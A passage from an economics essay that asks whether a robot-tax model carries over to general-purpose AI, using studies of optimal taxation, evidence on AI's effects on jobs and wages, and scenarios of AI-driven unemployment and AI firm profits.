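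The tax that replaces lost revenue from wages need not be a tax on AI. If the problem is that profits are taxed less than wages, the direct remedy is to tax profits more, whichever technology produced them, and Gordon and Patel argue for this. If AI is cheap and profits are low, a consumption tax still raises revenue from what people buy with the money AI saves them. Price and Suresh recommend relying more on corporate and excise taxes, and would consider special taxes on AI only if a few firms make windfall profits.

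### Why estimates of the best robot tax differ

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning put the best robot tax at 1 to 3.7 percent. Nakatani and Miyamoto put it at zero in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*. Both pairs use American data but study different questions.

Costinot and Werning used evidence of how much industrial robots had already changed wages at different points on the pay scale to estimate how large a robot tax would be worthwhile. They assumed, as the robot-tax paper does, that the government can base its income tax only on earnings. Their range describes one stage of automation and includes the 2.2 percent that Rebelo and colleagues recommend for their second decade. Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax can fall as robots spread.

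Nakatani and Miyamoto made automation equipment 50 percent more productive in their model and compared the economy before the change with the economy after it had fully adjusted. This leaves out the decades in between, when people who trained for the old economy are still working. Rebelo and colleagues tax robots only during those decades and also find a long-run robot tax of zero, so the two results are compatible.

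Their government can also recognise unskilled workers and send money to them alone, so it does not need to compress wages, which is the main reason for a robot tax in the other two studies. The tax's only remaining use is to fund transfers, and it is an inefficient way to do so. In this model the owners of capital build up a stock of robots over time, and a permanent tax keeps that stock permanently smaller.

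How easily robots can replace workers seems to matter less. The robot-tax paper treats robots and routine workers as perfect substitutes, while Nakatani and Miyamoto treat them as imperfect substitutes. When Nakatani and Miyamoto made the two much easier to substitute, the best robot tax was still zero.

Nakatani and Miyamoto measure welfare by adding up each group's percentage gain or loss, weighted by its share of the population. Low robot taxes made unskilled workers better off in their model, but the losses to everyone else were larger. A government that gave extra weight to unskilled workers could therefore choose a small robot tax even in the long run.

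## Whether a model of routine work fits general-purpose AI

Rebelo and colleagues write that their conclusions "apply to all forms of routine-biased technical progress," meaning progress that replaces routine workers and helps non-routine ones. In their model, routine workers are also the lower-paid group. The case for a robot tax therefore carries over to AI only if AI mostly replaces lower-paid workers and helps higher-paid ones. Software that does a bookkeeper's work for a finance director fits that description, but a system that can draft a contract and can't wire a house may not, because it could replace lawyers rather than lower-paid electricians.

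### If AI replaces the better-paid worker

The main argument for the tax becomes an argument against it if AI can do the job of the invented worker who earns $50 an hour and makes the $20 worker more productive. The $50 worker might be a lawyer, and the $20 worker an electrician who leaves quotes and paperwork to AI. A tax on AI would then protect the lawyer. If it lowered the electrician's wage to $19.50 and raised the lawyer's to $51, the electrician would make $780 in a 40-hour week, and the lawyer could match that in about 15.3 hours instead of 16. Because the lawyer could imitate the electrician more easily, the government would have to make the transfer to electricians less generous.

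This is an inference from the model; Rebelo and colleagues do not work through the case. Their reasoning would even favour a small subsidy for AI. If a subsidy moved the electrician's wage to $20.50 and the lawyer's to $49, the lawyer would need to work about 16.7 hours to match the electrician's pay. A small subsidy also wastes as little output as a small tax.

Rebelo and colleagues give every worker's welfare the same weight and do not treat a loss as a reason for help in itself, so who should get help depends on who earns less after AI has changed wages. If AI pushed the lawyer's wage down to $15 while the electrician's rose to $25, the lawyer would need help, and a tax on AI would narrow the gap again. A lawyer whose wage falls from $50 to $40 has lost a lot but is still better off than the electrician. A government that wants to protect people from large losses could still help that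 lawyer, but it would need a different argument.

AI could also mainly replace people in the middle of the pay scale. A tax would then narrow the gap between their wages and those at the top but widen the gap with those at the bottom. Rebelo and colleagues cite a model by Uwe Thuemmel that adds a third group, people in non-routine manual jobs such as cleaning, and describe his results as broadly consistent with theirs.

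Economists can also redo the calculation for whatever wage pattern AI produces, using Costinot and Werning's method, which doesn't require dividing workers into routine and non-routine. With good estimates of AI's effect on wages, they could work out whether the best tax is positive, zero or negative.

### Which workers AI affects

Older technologies mostly fitted the robot-tax model. Huben Liu, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Lawrence Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller, three of them at Rebelo's business school, compared patents from 1850 to 2024 with descriptions of the tasks in American jobs. They counted a task as exposed if a patented technology closely matched it. Technology generally favoured higher-paying jobs throughout the 20th century and hurt trades in manufacturing and transport, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026). The four economists project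 that AI will do the opposite over the next five to ten years, reducing demand for clerical, technical and managerial jobs relative to manual ones.

Their projection only partly supports the reversed example. They expect demand to fall most for jobs that need an average amount of education, rather than for jobs that need the most. They also project relative demand, so manual jobs could become a larger share of employment without growing in number.

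In *Workforce in motion*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect something closer to the robot-tax pattern. They estimate that more than 70 percent of the declining employment could be in the bottom two-fifths of the pay scale, mainly in office support, retail and transport, and about 60 percent of the growing employment in the top two-fifths. Their forecast also covers other kinds of automation and wider economic trends, so it is weaker evidence about the effects of AI alone.

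Much of the work AI can do is still routine in the ordinary sense. Call-centre agents who follow a script and clerks who copy invoices into a database are usually not well paid. AI that does their work and makes their managers more productive is a robot in the paper's sense. But the same AI model may serve a call centre and a law firm, and a tax on tokens makes it more expensive for both, so the tax's effect on the wage gap depends on the mix of uses. A government could try to tax only the uses that replace low-paid work, but it would have to rely on firms to report what they use AI for.

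Whether AI replaces or helps someone also depends on how much of the job it can do. Menaka Hampole, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller studied 58 million LinkedIn profiles from 2014 to 2023. They found that demand for workers fell where AI could do most of a job's tasks and rose where it could do only some, because people could spend more time on the rest. The net effect on employment was close to zero, according to Kellogg Insight's *The AI Tidal Wave Doesn’t Have to Drown Workers* (2025). Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so the finding mainly concerns earlier and narrower AI. A worker who gains from AI at first can lose once AI can do more of the job, a risk that non-routine workers never face in the robot-tax model.

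The most detailed recent evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026 and ranked their occupations by how many tasks AI could do. They found no widespread job loss. Total employment at the firms in the data grew about 6 percent from November 2022, compared with about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

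People aged 22 to 25 fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest, and this gap was up from 15 percent a year earlier. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

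Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use its AI model, Claude, to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell only in the occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. For workers over 40, working with AI was associated with slightly faster job growth. The researchers suggest that AI can replace knowledge that people learn from textbooks but complements knowledge that comes with experience. The data describe occupations and don't show which individuals use AI, so they can't be used to test Rebelo's remark that people who know how to use AI will replace those who don't.

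None of this proves that AI caused the gap. Employment trends in more and less exposed occupations already differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. In one comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference shrinks to about 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how many people in each occupation have a degree. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be replacing the kind of work they do.

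Rebelo and colleagues let the government tax each generation differently, so only imitation between people of the same age limits redistribution. The relevant comparison is therefore between 24-year-olds in more exposed and less exposed jobs. It is not between juniors and seniors, even though juniors resemble the model's lower-paid workers, whom AI replaces, and seniors resemble the higher-paid ones it helps. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so they probably pay better. If so, a tax on AI would widen the pay gap between people of that age.

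The affected age group is also different. The robot tax is meant to help older workers, but in the payroll data they are keeping their jobs while young workers are struggling to get hired.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a broader shortfall, which RAISE US, an organisation that Gina Raimondo helped to set up after serving as commerce secretary, and the Burning Glass Institute identified in November 2026. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict, a gap of about 4.5 percent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The decline again comes from a lack of hiring, not layoffs. The researchers name AI as one possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The total combines office assistants with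 executives, so it can't show whether the missing jobs were well paid.

On balance, the evidence doesn't establish that AI widens the wage gap in the way the robot-tax model requires, and some of it suggests that AI narrows the gap.

### Whether young people can choose safe work

The plan to end the robot tax after three decades assumes that young people know in advance how cheap robots will become and can choose their occupations accordingly. Students choosing a career today have no such forecast, and AI can improve substantially before they finish a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024.

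Ctirad Slavík and Hakki Yazici studied an economy in which workers never move between the low-skill and high-skill groups. Equipment replaces low-skill workers and helps high-skill ones. The best tax on equipment starts high and rises until the economy has settled, because low-skill workers never leave their group or stop working, so narrowing the wage gap is always useful.

This result depends on the lack of technical progress as well as the lack of choice. Rebelo and colleagues argue that with technical progress, the tax would fall to zero in this model too. AI is improving quickly, so a permanent and rising tax is probably the wrong conclusion. The higher, slowly fading tax in the robot-tax model with preset skills is a closer guide.

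If young people can't tell which work is safe, the government also has less reason to keep routine work unattractive so that they train. It could then be more generous to routine workers, and a tax that supports this generosity would be useful for longer. That would strengthen the case for an AI tax only if AI replaces lower-paid workers, whereas if it replaces better-paid ones, the case for a subsidy would last longer.

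Some work may well stay safe from automation for a long time. Seegmiller and his co-authors found that technology has displaced very few interpersonal tasks since 1850, and he expects this to continue. Young people may also find work in occupations that don't exist yet. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites evidence that new occupations added to employment in earlier waves of technology, particularly when inventions helped workers rather than replaced them.

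The model's assumption that older workers cannot change occupations looks more realistic. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate, and earning one is harder to justify at 55 than at 20.

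### Job losses instead of lower wages

Real employers often leave wages alone and hire fewer people, unlike employers in the robot-tax model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment had adjusted to AI but their base pay had not. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) combined two American labour surveys with measures of AI exposure and adoption. They found that since large language models arrived, the rates at which people find jobs or move between them have fallen more for the workers most affected than for others. The most affected workers have also changed what they do within their jobs more than others have, so some are adapting without changing jobs.

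Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, included unemployment in a model of the years to 2030. In the model, AI can do management, professional, sales and office work, but not physical work such as construction. Displaced workers have to look for jobs elsewhere, and a software engineer may find it hard to become an electrician. More jobs disappear when firms are slower to cut wages.

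Korinek and colleagues compare three scenarios and do not say how likely each one is. In the modest one, firms use AI for 4 percent of all tasks by 2030, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and unemployment rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. In the substantial one they use it for 12 percent of tasks, and GDP is 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. GDP is 32 percent higher, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. (The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Axios describes Korinek as an economist at Anthropic, which sells AI.)

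In the extreme scenario, cognitive wages end up 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, and other wages 34 percent higher. In the invented example, the $50 wage would fall to $44.25 and the $20 wage would rise to $26.80. The better-paid worker would still earn more, but by much less, as in the reversed example but on a large scale. A tax that slowed AI would limit both the fall in the $50 wage and the rise in the $20 wage.

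Unemployment gives a separate argument for taxing AI. Suppose a machine does an hour's work for $18 and a worker would accept $15, but the employer never pays less than $20 for that job. The employer buys the machine, and the worker is unemployed. A 12 percent tax would raise the machine's price to $20.16 and save the job, and the economy would no longer spend $18 on work that someone would do for $15. A 5 percent tax would raise the price only to $18.90, so the employer would still buy the machine. This is as true for a lawyer as for a clerk.

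A wage subsidy of $2.50 an hour would also save the job, without making AI more expensive for the people it helps. Either measure would be most useful while displaced workers are still looking for new jobs. Korinek and colleagues may understate how hard that period is, because workers who change occupation in their model immediately earn the same as those already in it. In practice, someone who changes occupation at 50 usually takes a pay cut.

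### AI companies that earn large profits

In the robot-tax model, robots are sold at cost, whereas AI companies may be able to charge much more than their costs. Rebelo and colleagues do not analyse that case, but their model gives some indication of what would change.

Suppose a company charges $15 for an AI service that costs $10 to supply. The $5 markup already supports the wages of the people the service could replace, as a 50 percent robot tax would, but the money goes to shareholders. If the service sold at cost, a small tax would deter only customers who valued it at little more than $10, so the economy would lose almost nothing. At $15, the tax deters customers who valued the service at about $15, and the economy loses about $5 for each one lost, so the argument that a small tax does almost no economic harm no longer works. If the company instead cuts its price to keep those customers,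 the tax comes partly out of its profit but does less to support wages.

Profits also change who needs to pay tax. A robot tax narrows the gap between two groups of workers but does little about the gap between workers and shareholders. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. Dynan and colleagues consider changing both who owns capital and how the government taxes it in a future where more income goes to capital. If competition forces AI companies to sell at close to cost, the robot-tax model's assumption is reasonable and this objection is much weaker.

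When automation is complete in the model, there is no robot tax and non-routine workers pay for transfers to everyone else. General-purpose AI might eventually replace most non-routine workers too. The case for transfers would then be even stronger, but most of the money would have to come from the owners of AI and other capital.
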